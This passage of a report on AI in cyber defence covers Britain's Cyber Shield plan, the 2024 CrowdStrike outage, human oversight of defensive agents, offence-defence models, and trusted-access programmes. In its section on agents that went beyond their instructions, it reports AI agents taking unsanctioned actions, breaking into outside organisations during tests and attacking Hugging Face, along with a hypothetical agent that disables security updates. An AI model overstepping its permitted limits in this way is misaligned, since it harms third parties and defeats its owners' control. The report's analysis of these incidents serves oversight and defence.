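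Logs alone give weaker proof than code, because they show only what happened during the period they cover. Three months of logs would miss a payroll program that connects to the tax office once a year. Chismon accepts that nobody has yet made autonomous defensive action safe enough to rely on, and he advises organisations to keep improving their security by traditional means.

### Britain's Cyber Shield

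The NCSC nevertheless plans to automate much more. In July 2026 it published its plan for Cyber Shield, a national defence system with two kinds of AI agent. "Red" agents would look for weaknesses as an attacker does, and "blue" agents would defend against threats in real time. According to The Record's *Britain plans to build autonomous AI 'Cyber Shield' to defend nation*, the agents would work across critical national infrastructure, and the organisations that own the infrastructure would control them.

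Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Touts National Scale, AI-Powered “Cyber Shield” for Defense* lists six things the system needs:

- AI that is reliable and explainable enough for live systems
- agents that communicate securely while each organisation controls its own
- automatic discovery and repair of vulnerabilities
- real-time sharing of information about threats between organisations
- national scanning of important internet addresses for exposed flaws
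- rapid national countermeasures, such as blocking malicious domains

The scanning already exists in some form, but fully autonomous repair doesn't. TechRadar's *UK cyber defenses ‘likely’ to be breached, warns AI minister* mentions two government pilots that have helped find and patch more than 1,000 vulnerabilities. This is some evidence that AI can speed up repair, but not that agents can do it unsupervised.

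The July plan had no timetable, but by November Cyber Shield was a five-year programme in which the NCSC provides the platform and data while companies build the tools, according to techUK's *NCSC Annual Review*. Conventus Law's *UK National Cyber Security Centre calls for input* explains that the agents are to start by identifying vulnerabilities and threats, and move towards automatic repair later. This order makes the plan compatible with Chismon's warning. Also in November, the NCSC said that AI agents would in time be the best defence against tools like ARTEX, but that programmes to build them needed time to mature (Infosecurity Magazine, *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools*).

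By the five tests, some parts of Cyber Shield are much riskier than others. Scanning changes nothing on the machines it examines. A national block on a domain is easy to lift but can affect the whole country. If an agent blocks a payment company's domain by mistake, every shop that uses the company loses its service at once. Sharing information could spread mistakes as well as warnings, because one organisation's false alarm might lead dozens of others to disconnect the same harmless service.

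Outside experts welcomed the idea but doubted that Britain could carry it out. In Computer Weekly's *Cyber field doubts promise of Cyber Shield*, Michael Adjej of Illumio says that old equipment and slow patching will keep defence from running at machine speed, and that public bodies may struggle to afford it. Kevin Marriott of Immersive asks what will happen to the flaws that the scanners find. Michael Jepson of CybaVerse argues that attackers mostly get in through weak passwords and poor configuration, which an AI agent often wouldn't flag. Rik Ferguson of Forescout supports the plan but warns in Professional Security's *Cyber Shield comments* that in hospitals and industrial plants the wrong defensive action can cause as much disruption as the attack.

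All four work for security companies that could gain or lose business from a national system. Marriott's doubt is well founded, because many of the flaws Anthropic reported are still unpatched. Jepson is only partly right, because ARTEX finds leaked passwords and bad configurations very well and a red agent could look for the same things, though somebody would still have to get the owner to fix them.

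### How one faulty update spread in July 2024

CrowdStrike's Falcon program watches customers' computers for signs of attack. On 19 July 2024 a faulty update to Falcon crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines, by Microsoft's estimate. The update was automatic, and neither an AI decision nor an attacker was involved.

Falcon runs in the core of Windows, where it can monitor what other programs do and malware can't easily switch it off. It regularly receives small files that describe new kinds of attack. One of these files made Falcon read memory outside the permitted area, and Windows crashed. CrowdStrike tested these files with a checking program before release, but the program had a bug and passed this one. The company distributed the file to customers around the world without trying it on a small group first. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals postponed appointments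 and operations.

CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. By then many machines were crashing each time they started, so they couldn't stay running long enough to receive the correction. Technicians had to repair many of them one by one, which took days in some places, although the update had looked easy to reverse.

CrowdStrike afterwards began releasing such files in stages. If it had sent the faulty file to 1% of those machines first and watched them for an hour, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. But staging leaves the other 99% without protection against a new attack for that hour. The delay usually does little harm, but it can do a lot when an attack is already spreading.

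Imperial College London's *The UK Cyber Growth Action Plan Brochure* notes that when systems are shared, one poorly tested patch can have global consequences, even without an attacker. A company that sells the same AI agent to thousands of customers would create the same dependence. If that agent mistook a harmless new program for malware, it could disconnect machines at all of those customers within minutes.

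### Agents that went beyond their instructions

A faulty update file does the same thing on every similar machine, but an AI agent chooses how to carry out its task and may choose something its owner never wanted. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners imagine an agent that is told to keep a system running as much as possible and switches off security updates because they require restarts.

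In 2026, AI agents given security tasks sometimes exceeded their instructions. The UK's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions in 122 runs, so at least 84% of the runs had none. ICAEW, the accountants' professional body, reported in *Cyber roundup new AI agent risks and how to address them* that the agents had unrestricted internet access. In its incident report, the institute credited human review and good security practice with limiting the damage.

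AI companies had similar incidents in their own tests. TechRadar reports two disclosures by Anthropic and one each by Meta and Google, in addition to those by OpenAI, whose agents attacked Hugging Face. Anthropic's first disclosure, in July, was that its models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured evaluations, according to Anadolu Agency. Google said in September that its Gemini model had breached three companies during a security test. Martin reports that in most of these incidents the models got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed passwords.

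We can't tell from these cases how often a defensive agent would overstep, because the testers had asked the agents to break into systems, sometimes with safeguards switched off, and a defender would give very different orders. But a defensive agent that overstepped could do harm without first breaking into somebody else's machine, as an agent in an attack test must, because it already has the passwords and permissions to disconnect servers and close accounts.

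A written instruction to stay within certain bounds is therefore not enough. The company has to withhold the permissions the agent doesn't need and make sure the agent can't grant them to itself. Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, concluded from the summer's incidents that detecting such behaviour afterwards will not be enough without real-time oversight.

### When people approve too readily

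Real-time oversight works only if the person doing it pays attention. *Tips for Leaders on Delegating Security Work to AI Agents* warns security managers to expect approvers to trust an agent's proposals too readily.

Suppose an agent proposes 300 actions in an eight-hour shift, and one in 200 is wrong. A human reviewer has 96 seconds for each action and meets about three wrong ones every two shifts. Because nearly every proposal she checks turns out to be correct, she may start checking less carefully. If she reads only the agent's summary, she will also miss any error in how the agent read the logs.

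Axelsson described the opposite failure, where operators stop believing a device that is usually wrong. In both cases, people judge an alarm or proposal by how often earlier ones were right, and look less closely at the current one. The consequences can be serious. Israeli officers said they often approved a strike after spending about 20 seconds on a name that Lavender had marked.

Human review can still help. ICAEW reports that the institute's findings favour vigilant people over technical barriers for more capable agents. But review is no guarantee, since OpenAI's staff investigated a true alarm in June 2026 and let the test continue.

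Companies can measure how well their reviewers check proposals. The guide recommends rechecking a sample of those they approve. A company can also slip in proposals it knows are wrong and count how many the reviewers approve. Airports test their X-ray screeners this way, by occasionally adding the image of a weapon to the scan of a harmless bag.

People may also lose the skill to check the agent's work. Analysts learn what an attack looks like by working through thousands of ordinary alarms, the work that companies hand to agents first. The guide advises managers to plan another way for junior staff to learn. This is a practitioner's warning, not a measured result, but the CrowdStrike outage showed why such skills matter, because its victims needed people who could repair machines without the usual tools. A team could keep in practice by handling some alarms without the agent each week.

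### Who answers for a wrong action

Chismon's demand that a person answer for each action is hard to meet unless everyone knows who that person is. In May 2026 the NCSC told organisations to decide, before deploying an agent, who owns it, approves its access, monitors it, reviews incidents and can stop it. It added that an agent is not ready for use if its owner can't understand, monitor or contain what it does, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*. The guide for security managers would record the responsible person's name and job title, so that a successor takes over the duty.

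It can be unfair to blame the person named as responsible. Donald McFarlane, a board member of the security company Xcape, argues in Global Security Mag that liability should follow control, causation, intent and duty of care. An operator who gives an agent passwords with extensive access and too little supervision would be liable for negligence, and a model's developer would be liable for defects it should have foreseen. The reviewer with 96 seconds per proposal had little control, so by this standard she bears little of the blame for a bad approval, and whoever set her workload bears most of it.

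The same reasoning counts against calling an agent "rogue". Bernard Montel of the security company Tenable told TechRadar that the word dangerously deflects blame from the people who built and ran the system. TechRadar reported that, as of October 2026, none of the companies whose agents had escaped from tests had been punished for it.

### Approval, veto, limits and rollback

A company can supervise an agent in several ways, which differ in how long the agent waits and in how they fail.

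| Form of oversight | How it works | Delay | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of each step | The agent waits until a person agrees | Minutes to hours | The reviewer is asleep, or approves without looking |
| Veto | The agent announces an action and takes it unless somebody objects in time | Whatever the company sets | Nobody reads the announcement |
| Pre-set limits | The agent acts alone, but only in permitted ways and up to a set number of times | None | A wrong action falls within the limits, or a necessary one doesn't |
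| Automatic rollback | The agent acts, and a separate program restores the old settings if a check fails | None | The damage is permanent, or the action disables the rollback |

Approval suits actions with a high break-even point, such as cutting off the hospital, if someone is available to give it. A veto takes less of people's time, but the system acts unless someone objects, so on a Sunday night there may be no human oversight.

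Pre-set limits work best when the company chooses them separately for each kind of action. The guide for security managers sorts actions into reading data, making changes the agent can undo, sending messages outside the team, spending money and deleting things. An agent might read mailboxes by itself but need approval to delete each message. If an agent reads text that attackers may have written, the guide advises requiring approval for anything costly or hard to undo. Krell similarly recommends that companies approve whole classes of low-risk, reversible actions in advance. A cap on the number of actions also matters, because it stops a repeated mistake from spreading the way CrowdStrike's did.

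Network engineers use a form of rollback. Some routers apply new settings and then restore the old ones unless the engineer confirms the change within a few minutes, so an engineer who locks himself out regains access. The same timeout could be dangerous against an intruder, who would only have to wait if the system reconnected an isolated laptop because nobody had confirmed the isolation. The rollback should therefore depend on evidence that the alarm was false or that the action broke something. It should also run on a machine that the action can't cut off, and the company should test it beforehand.

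Most companies will need to give the agent more freedom for some actions than for others. In the case of the criminal who logged in as an accounts clerk at 2:10 a.m., the company might let its agent isolate the clerk's computer and end her sessions at once, with a cap of ten computers an hour. The agent could alert the engineer on call before disconnecting the file server, and go ahead after five minutes unless he objects. Only a named manager could approve cutting off the whole network.

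The company can then adjust these permissions as it learns how the agent performs. The guide suggests that each permission to act without approval should expire unless the responsible person renews it, and that managers should reconsider it if, for example, staff have to undo two of the agent's actions in a quarter. Managers should not read too much into a clean record. An agent that has made no mistakes in 300 actions could still have an error rate of up to about 1%, and 300 routine cases are little evidence of how it would behave when an attacker is trying to mislead it.

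Roth would reduce the number of these decisions by giving attackers less to reach. He wants there to be a good reason for every open port, plug-in, long-lived password and connection to a supplier, and would withdraw some services entirely. Removing a service can also cause disruption, but staff can first check who still uses it and then remove it at a quiet time, instead of in the middle of an attack.

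## Whether AI favours attack or defence in computer networks

If Chismon is right that defenders can't use AI as freely as attackers can, AI should shift the offence-defence balance towards attackers. This balance compares how much an attacker must spend to succeed with how much a defender must spend to prevent it. Some researchers expect the same shift for other reasons, while others think AI will favour defenders once enough of them use it.

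### What the balance measures

The idea comes from the study of war. In 1978 the political scientist Robert Jervis distinguished two meanings of the claim that attackers have the advantage. One is that a dollar spent on attack achieves more than a dollar spent on defence, and the other is that striking first is better than waiting. Most later work, including *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019), has concentrated on the first. If an attacker needs $3 million of forces to overcome $1 million of defences, the balance is three to one in the defender's favour.

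People commonly assume the reverse about computer networks, though scholars have argued about it for decades. Part of the difficulty is disagreement about costs. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, mentions estimates of the cost of an offensive operation that differ by a factor of a million.

In *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?* (2017), Slayton measures the balance by gains as well as costs. She subtracts what each side spends on an operation from what it gains, then compares the two results. Because gains and costs depend on who is attacking whom and why, she thinks it makes sense to talk about the balance only for a particular operation between particular adversaries.

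Slayton's main example in the Belfer Center's *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense* is Stuxnet, a program that the United States and Israel used to sabotage Iran's uranium enrichment. She estimates that it probably cost the attackers far more than it cost Iran, and delayed the nuclear programme by less than three months. The largest expense was finding out how Iran ran its centrifuges, information that its engineers mostly hadn't stored on computers. A model that writes exploits would have saved the attackers only part of the cost. But both sides valued the nuclear programme at far more than they spent, so an expensive attack can still be worthwhile. A review for ISSF, an academic forum on international security, suggests that this payoff matters more than the cost of one very large operation against an isolated plant.

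### When more effort on both sides helps the attacker

AI lets both sides search for flaws with far more effort than before. Garfinkel and Dafoe asked what happens to the balance when both sides increase their effort together. In their model, a program has *N* flaws. The attacker finds *A* of them at random, the defender finds *D* at random, and neither number can exceed *N*. A flaw that the defender has also found is no use to the attacker, so the expected number of zero-days the attacker holds is

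**A × (N − D) / N**

The table works this out for a program with 100 flaws.

| Flaws the defender finds | Zero-days if the attacker finds as many | Zero-days if the attacker finds twice as many, up to 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 18 |
| 25 | 19 | 38 |
| 50 | 25 | 50 |
| 75 | 19 | 25 |
| 90 | 9 | 10 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 |

At first the two sides mostly find different flaws, so when both search harder, the attacker has more flaws to exploit. Later, once the defender has found most of the flaws, further searching by both sides leaves the attacker with fewer. Garfinkel and Dafoe compare this to building a wall along a border, where half a wall is much less than half as useful as a whole one because an invader can go round the end, as Germany did in 1940 when it avoided the fortified part of the French frontier.

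However, the defender's advantage arrives late. If both sides find 99 of the 100 flaws, the attacker can still expect to hold about one zero-day, which may be enough for an attack. Garfinkel and Dafoe add that AI tools may be more likely than people to find the same flaws as each other, which would help the defender sooner. The PHP flaws, which three groups found at almost the same time, are an example.

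The model assumes that nobody adds new flaws during the search, but programmers add them constantly. If they add *r* flaws a month and the defender removes a share *q* of those present each month, the number of flaws settles at *r/q*. With ten new flaws a month and a removal rate of 20%, it settles at 50. If AI doubles the removal rate, the number falls to 25, but if AI also helps programmers write twice as much code that is just as faulty, it returns to 50. CSET, the Georgetown University research centre where Lohn works, expects AI to make the world's software larger and more complex. Garfinkel and Dafoe think the long run would clearly favour defenders only if defenders can find most of their flaws faster than new ones appear.

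In the model, every flaw also becomes harmless as soon as the defender finds it. This is too optimistic, since most of the flaws Anthropic reported to maintainers are still unpatched.

Some attacks don't follow the pattern. Garfinkel and Dafoe give the example of missiles fired at a ship. If the ship fires one interceptor at each missile and nine in ten interceptors hit, ten missiles will score one hit on average and a hundred will score ten. More effort on both sides keeps favouring the attacker, because the ship can't fill the sky with interceptors. Garfinkel and Dafoe leave open whether deceptive emails work the same way. Such emails probably do as long as each one gives another employee a chance to make a mistake, but a company can prevent much of the harm by requiring a second proof of identity as well as a password.

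Other models describe how each side reacts to the other's spending. In *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022), the attacker at first responds to stronger defences by spending more. When matching the defender is no longer profitable, the attacker cuts back, then gives up once the defender's spending reaches what the paper calls the price of deterrence. This applies to a thief who wants a profit, but deterring a government that wants military secrets may cost more than any company can afford.

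*The Adversarial Discount* (2026) presents a less encouraging model. It divides the effect of one more unit of offensive AI by the effect of one more unit of defensive AI, so a ratio below 1 favours the defender. Offensive AI also weakens defensive AI in the model, so the more a defender installs, the more an attacker gains by undermining it, and a ratio that began below 1 can rise. Attackers undermine defensive AI when they fool a detector or give a defending agent false instructions. The model shows that a defender's early advantage can shrink, but it is not evidence that this has happened in practice.

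### The race to install a patch

Once a flaw becomes public, finding it no longer matters and the race is between the attacker's exploit and the defender's patch. Suppose attackers take an average of *T* days to build an exploit and use it against a given company, and are equally likely to succeed on each day that passes. The chance that they have not done so after *D* days is e^(−D/T). If the company installs the patch on day *D*, the chance that an attacker has exploited the flaw by then is

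**P(exploited before the patch) = 1 − e^(−D/T)**

With *D* = 30 and *T* = 60, this is 39%. If AI cuts *T* to 5 days while the company still takes 30, it rises to over 99%.

| Days until the patch is installed (D) | T = 60 days | T = 5 days | T = 1 day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 39% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 14 | 21% | 94% | over 99% |
| 5 | 8% | 63% | 99% |
| 1 | 2% | 18% | 63% |

AI can shorten *D* too, by writing, testing and installing the patch. The risk depends only on the ratio of *D* to *T*, so it stays the same if AI makes both sides ten times faster. If *T* falls from 60 days to 5, a company that used to patch in 30 days has to do it in two and a half days to keep its risk at 39%, and in about six hours to lower it to 5%.

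The same advance in AI can therefore leave one company slightly safer and another much more exposed. If a company cuts its patching time from seven days to twelve hours as *T* falls from 60 days to 5, its risk goes from 11% to 10%. For a company that still takes 30 days to patch, the risk rises from 39% to near certainty.

Many organisations rely on old software, employ too few security staff and install patches slowly. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) calls these trailing-edge organisations. It cites a British government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, 40% used two-factor authentication, and 19% had given any staff security training in the past year. The 32% figure covers policies, so the share that actually patch within two weeks may be lower or higher.

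The formula gives the risk for a company that somebody is trying to attack. If attackers target only one company in 20, a risk of 39% becomes about 2%. Murphy and Stone argue that AI also raises the share of companies targeted, because it makes small and obscure ones worth attacking. If attackers target half of all companies and *T* falls to 5 days, the risk for a company that takes 30 days to patch rises from 2% to about 50%.

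The formula simplifies what happens in practice. It measures time from when the flaw becomes public, so it leaves out zero-days. Other defences may also stop an attacker who exploits a flaw from doing serious damage. And a filter like the one Cloudflare used against the PHP attacks can protect a company before it patches, which shortens *D* without changing the flawed software.

### Why AI may favour attackers

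Murphy and Stone think companies that neglect security have had some reason to. Until recently, an attack needed skilled people at most steps, and there were far fewer of these people than vulnerable companies. Many skilled people preferred well-paid legal jobs, and some of the rest feared arrest. A small manufacturer could reasonably expect not to be attacked, and it bore little of the harm when thieves took its customers' data. Companies like this tend to spend more on security only after an attack.

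*To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (Zhuo, Ding and colleagues, 2026) explains how AI, by lowering the cost of each attempt, can make attacks profitable even when most of them fail. Suppose one attempt in 200 succeeds and brings in £5,000, so that each attempt is worth £25 on average. A hacker whose time costs £300 a day would lose money by spending a day on each attempt, but an AI agent that makes each attempt for £2 would earn an average profit of £23. The agent can also adapt to unusual or custom-built software, which older automated attacks couldn't handle.

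Lohn points out that the same economics could help small defenders. If expert-level AI becomes widely available, a small firm could configure its systems as well as a bank does, and might even be harder to break into because it has less to protect. But the firm has to adopt the AI and act on its advice, and a company that hasn't switched on two-factor authentication may not do that either. It will probably gain most from protection that requires no effort, such as the security built into its employees' phones or its cloud provider's systems.

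CNAS's *Tipping the Scales* (2025), a report by Withers for a Washington think tank, warns that computing costs could favour attackers. The most capable AI increasingly needs a lot of computation each time it runs. If checking one program thoroughly cost £1,000, a company with 5,000 programs would have to pay £5 million to check them all, while an attacker could pick ten and pay £10,000.

This argument is strongest for software that only one company uses. When thousands of companies use the same program, its maker can check it once for all of them. Lohn similarly argues that defenders far outnumber attackers and share what they learn, so an attack on one company can produce a signature that protects the rest. Attackers who share an exploit risk revealing it to defenders.

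Withers also considers what would happen if AI ran entire attacks. Cyberattacks played a fairly modest part in Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine, though many experts had expected them to be decisive. A sophisticated attack takes months of planning and thousands of hours of work, which makes it hard to time with an invasion. AI that removed this bottleneck would make cyberattacks much more useful in war.

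Lohn replies that an operation stays slow if any essential part of it stays slow. Suppose an attack takes 100 days, and 60 of them are spent gathering information from human sources and waiting to avoid suspicion. If AI makes the other 40 days of work ten times faster, the attack still takes 64 days. Attacks that need little secrecy or local knowledge, such as most theft for ransom, have fewer slow parts and so would speed up much more.

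The oldest argument that attackers have the advantage is that they need only one opening, while a defender has to protect everything. Lohn shows that the strength of this argument depends on how the two sides' knowledge overlaps. If a defending agent blocks 99.9% of all possible techniques and a weaker attacking agent tries 1,000 at random, there is a 63% chance that at least one gets through. But if the defender knows everything the attacker knows, none will. AI models trained on similar data probably fall somewhere between these two cases.

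One working technique is also rarely enough for an attack. An intruder may have to get past a firewall, an antivirus program and a detector that watches for odd behaviour. If there are four defences and each stops half of all attempts, a single attempt has a 6% chance of success. The chance that at least one of fifty attempts succeeds is 96%, as long as the defender learns nothing from the failures. A defender who notices the first ten and changes something can do much better, so repeated attempts are most useful against organisations where nobody is watching for them.

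Chismon argues that attackers also have clearer signals of success, and Withers thinks they can tolerate unreliable AI more easily because they care less about collateral damage. But errors such as the passwords that Claude invented for the GTG-1002 spies do matter to an attacker who wants to steal a particular secret unnoticed, while a criminal who will accept money from any of 10,000 victims can ignore them.

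### Why AI may favour defenders

Defenders own the network and decide how it works. Lohn notes that they can place powerful computers next to their data, record whatever they like and run a large model over all of it. Attackers inside the network must rely on a small program or keep sending data to a model elsewhere, and either may expose them. These limits don't apply when attackers search for flaws in open-source software, because they can do that on their own machines.

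Defenders can also slow activity on a network because they own it. A company could hold any unusually large file transfer for an hour until somebody approves it. This would occasionally delay honest employees' work, but a ten-minute theft would take at least an hour and ten minutes, and a person would see it. CSET thinks defenders can use such delays to gain more from AI than attackers do, but it calls this advantage far from guaranteed. It depends on AI doing the defensive work reliably and on defenders keeping up as others find new flaws faster.

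The strongest defence is to repair a flaw before release, because then no user ever has the flawed version or needs to rush to install a patch. Developers have the source code and can run an AI model on every change. Google's AI found a flaw in the widely used database program SQLite that human reviewers had missed, and the developers fixed it before release. Developers may also be able to prove mathematically that some programs are free of certain kinds of flaw. Lohn writes that if AI makes such proofs easy to produce, even a superhuman attacker will have fewer ways in.

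None of this repairs the software that companies already use. A hospital may keep a scanner for 15 years, even after the maker of its control program has gone out of business. Murphy and Stone accept that the best-equipped companies can use new methods quickly, but argue that we can infer little from this about everyone else.

Lennart Maschmeyer of the Georgia Institute of Technology expects AI to help defenders more than attackers in the long run. In the Irregular Warfare Initiative's *AI in Cyber Conflict*, he argues that AI is good at the quick, accurate detection defenders need but weak at the creativity and deception attackers need. An AI agent may work faster than a human spy, but it is also easier to detect. He expects this to matter most for the most ambitious state operations, which depend on staying hidden.

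Maschmeyer's main example supports his argument less well than he suggests. He writes that Hugging Face detected OpenAI's agents almost instantly, but the company needed a weekend to stop them, even though they were noisy. AI is also better at deception than he acknowledges, at least when the victim is another AI model, as the cover stories in Canale's simulated network showed. His point that AI agents are noisy is stronger, and it implies that an attacker who needs secrecy will keep people involved and give up some speed.

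He also expects attackers to do well in the short term, especially against small and medium-sized companies that are slow to adopt AI. The National Academies also expect attackers to benefit first, because AI easily speeds up the search for flaws, the writing of exploits and the deception of employees. Later, defenders might have AI continuously check their systems, repair flaws and investigate alarms, using a shared, up-to-date picture of the network that an attacker would find hard to obtain. The experts present this as a possibility that will need sustained investment, and the consultation makes no formal findings.

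The two sides therefore disagree less than they seem to. Withers writes that the outcome isn't fixed, and few of these writers doubt that attackers can gain while defenders are slow to adapt. They disagree about how long that will last and how many organisations will ever catch up. The patching figures suggest that the second question matters more, because an average improvement in defence does little to protect a company that still takes a month to install a patch.

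Improving defence can also help attackers directly, because they can use the same models as software makers to find flaws. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that work on defensive AI may speed up offensive AI and shift the balance between them in unpredictable ways.

### What tests of AI attackers measure

The best evidence that AI has lowered the skill needed for an attack comes from the American research institute RAND. In an earlier study, RAND gave people hacking exercises, with up to eight hours to break into a prepared system and the help of the best chatbots of August 2025. The chatbots made no statistically significant difference, and hardly anyone solved the harder exercises, even among people with some security training.

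Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, then gave the same exercises to Claude Code, running the models Sonnet and Opus 4.6. It solved each one in under an hour, and the model use for the whole set cost less than $20. The researchers wrote simple instructions that required no real knowledge of hacking, and stepped in only when a process had stalled. In one case an agent used what a different model had left behind on the target, which saved time and money. If a company removes an intruder but leaves the intruder's tools in place, it could make the next attack easier in the same way.

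The models were newer and also worked as agents instead of chatbots, so the comparison doesn't show what caused the improvement. But the result matters more to a would-be attacker than its cause. Sperisen and colleagues think it reasonable to assume that unskilled people can attack many unpatched systems now or will be able to soon.

RAND's exercises did not test whether the attack would succeed against an active defender, because nobody was defending the systems. The UK's AI Security Institute tests models on cyber ranges, which are artificial networks built for practice attacks. Sperisen and colleagues describe these as passive, vulnerable systems too, and take the institute's report on Claude Mythos Preview to suggest that models may soon solve them so completely that the ranges can no longer be used to compare strong models. With nobody to notice the intruder, change a password or disconnect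 a machine, a model loses little by acting in ways that are easy to detect.

Such tests therefore probably overstate how well a model would do against a bank with analysts on duty all night. They may be fairly realistic for a small firm with nobody watching its network, the kind of firm Murphy and Stone worry about.

They also measure only one side. To find out which side AI helps more, researchers would need to test the same attack under four conditions, with and without AI on each side. Suppose human attackers got in 20% of the time against human defenders, and giving the attackers AI raised this to 50%. If the defenders then got AI too and the rate fell to 15%, AI would have helped the defenders on balance; if it fell only to 40%, AI would have helped the attackers. Researchers who gave AI only to the attackers would measure 50% in both cases.

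Balassone and colleagues' matches between AI agents come closer to this, but they had no human teams for comparison, and the attacking and defending tasks weren't equally hard. Sperisen and colleagues want more tests with active defenders, though these are expensive and their results depend on the defenders' skill. The National Academies report that there is still no widely accepted way to measure how well AI attacks or defends.

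### Record patching, and whether attacks have risen

In June 2026 the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that frontier AI could transform cyber operations within months. On 22 September Martin reported that software makers had since issued patches at record rates, but that nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks.

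This is some evidence against the gloomier forecasts. In August 2025 Murphy and Stone predicted a dramatic increase in attacks in the near future, and a year later there was no clear sign of one. But their reasoning could be right even if their timing was wrong. Criminals need time to adopt new tools, and they still need people to negotiate ransoms or sell stolen data. Victims can take months to discover a break-in, particularly one by spies, and many never announce it. So a rise that began in the summer might not have been visible by September.

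Record numbers of patches are also ambiguous evidence. They reflect how much work software makers are doing, but customers become safer only if they install the patches promptly.

The wave of attempts to exploit the PHP flaws and the FBI's alert about ARTEX both came in the autumn. Both are serious, but they don't show that the total number of attacks has risen. A few large campaigns can coincide with a fall in ordinary crime, and ARTEX may have replaced older tools in attacks that would have happened anyway.

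Establishing a trend requires counting attacks the same way before and after the new AI tools appeared, and counting attempts separately from breaches. Suppose attackers used to make 10,000 attempts a month and succeed in 5% of them. If AI lets them make 100,000 attempts against better defences, and 0.5% succeed, there are still 500 breaches a month. A firewall company that counts attempts could then truthfully report that attacks had risen tenfold, while an insurer that counts breaches could report no change.

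## Who gets the strongest defensive AI, and when

If attackers gain from AI mainly before defenders have adapted, an AI company can try to give defenders more time. Under a policy known as trusted access, it lets trusted organisations use a capable new model to find and repair flaws before attackers have a model as good. This works only if the company admits the right organisations and they finish the work before somebody releases an equally capable model without controls.

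### Project Glasswing

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026 with eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. It also admitted more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). They could use Claude Mythos Preview to search their own and open-source code for flaws, and to try to break into their own networks. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use of the model. It did not plan to release the model to the public because it did not yet have safeguards that could block the model's most dangerous output.

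Starting with big software makers is sensible, because one repair in Windows or Linux can protect everyone who installs it. But other organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more places on 2 June. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) reports that the new members included power, water and health care companies, and cites a Financial Times report that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency had received access.

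There is some evidence that access made a difference. *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*, an article from the Romanian news agency Mediafax, reproduces a social media post summarising a paper that compares 13 large American firms in Glasswing with 267 Chinese technology firms, which Anthropic doesn't allow to join. The Glasswing firms' disclosures of flaws rose by about 120% relative to the Chinese firms', but by only about 40% relative to those of 26 large firms from outside China. The lower figure is probably the better guide because those firms are more like the Glasswing firms. However, Anthropic chose the members and may have picked firms that were already about to search harder for flaws. The paper also doesn't measure how many patches were installed.

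### How Anthropic vets applicants

On 6 October 2026, Anthropic opened three levels of access to applicants and began moving Glasswing's members to the highest one. The table draws on Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Responding to intrusions, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
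| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Main evidence | Proof of identity, a description of the work | Background checks, proof of professional standing | Authority to test such systems, and a reason why Red Team Access is not enough |
| Most users allowed | No default limit | 75 | 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |

A firm that tests other companies' security can prove its standing with an industry accreditation or a recent public credit for finding a vulnerability. A smaller firm without either needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with professional certificates, and a recent report or client reference. The US government helps review every application for Specialized Access.

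Approval covers only an organisation's own systems. The organisation needs separate permission to work for clients, who may see finished results but may not query the model themselves. Every tier forbids extortion, denial-of-service attacks (flooding a system until it stops working) and the mass destruction of data. Anthropic normally records what members do to check for misuse, and it may withdraw access whenever it sees activity that breaks its policies.

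These checks would have hindered the GTG-1002 spies, who got Claude's help in 2025 just by claiming to work for security firms. The checks are less likely to stop a patient government, which can register a company, wait a year and hire two certified testers. It could also steal an approved user's login. Anthropic therefore requires members to replace the keys that connect their software to the model at least every seven days, and will stop accepting these keys for Defense Access from 15 December.

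Vetting could also help with the problem Hugging Face had in July, when commercial models refused to analyse the attack on it. Defense Access covers that kind of work. But a company in the middle of an intrusion can't wait two days for its application to be answered, so it has to join beforehand. Anthropic warns that its filters may still block some permitted work.

### OpenAI's Daybreak

OpenAI started its own programme, Daybreak, in May 2026. CyberScoop's *Daybreak is OpenAI’s answer to the AI arms race in cybersecurity* described it as more open than Anthropic's offer, but with access still carefully restricted. The first of its two tiers, Daybreak Blue, is for defensive tasks such as reviewing code, analysing malware and checking patches, and individuals can apply. The second, Daybreak Red, is for authorised attack tests and vulnerability research, and only organisations can apply.

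Approved users in both tiers get models that refuse fewer security requests, but Blue doesn't cover the newest models. OpenAI reduces refusals for Blue members on GPT-6 Sol, for example, while GPT-6.2 Astra keeps its ordinary safeguards for anyone without Red. GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI introduced in November, requires further approval even for Red members. A maintainer working alone can therefore get fewer refusals on an older model, but can use the newest one only with its ordinary safeguards.

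OpenAI considers an applicant's identity, the risk, the intended use and how much the applicant could strengthen cybersecurity more widely. That last criterion probably favours a company that protects thousands of customers over a school that protects itself. Buying a contract doesn't guarantee admission. Members aren't allowed to pass their access on to customers. Since August, however, a separate partner programme has put OpenAI's cyber models into security companies' products (OpenAI, *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands*, 2026).

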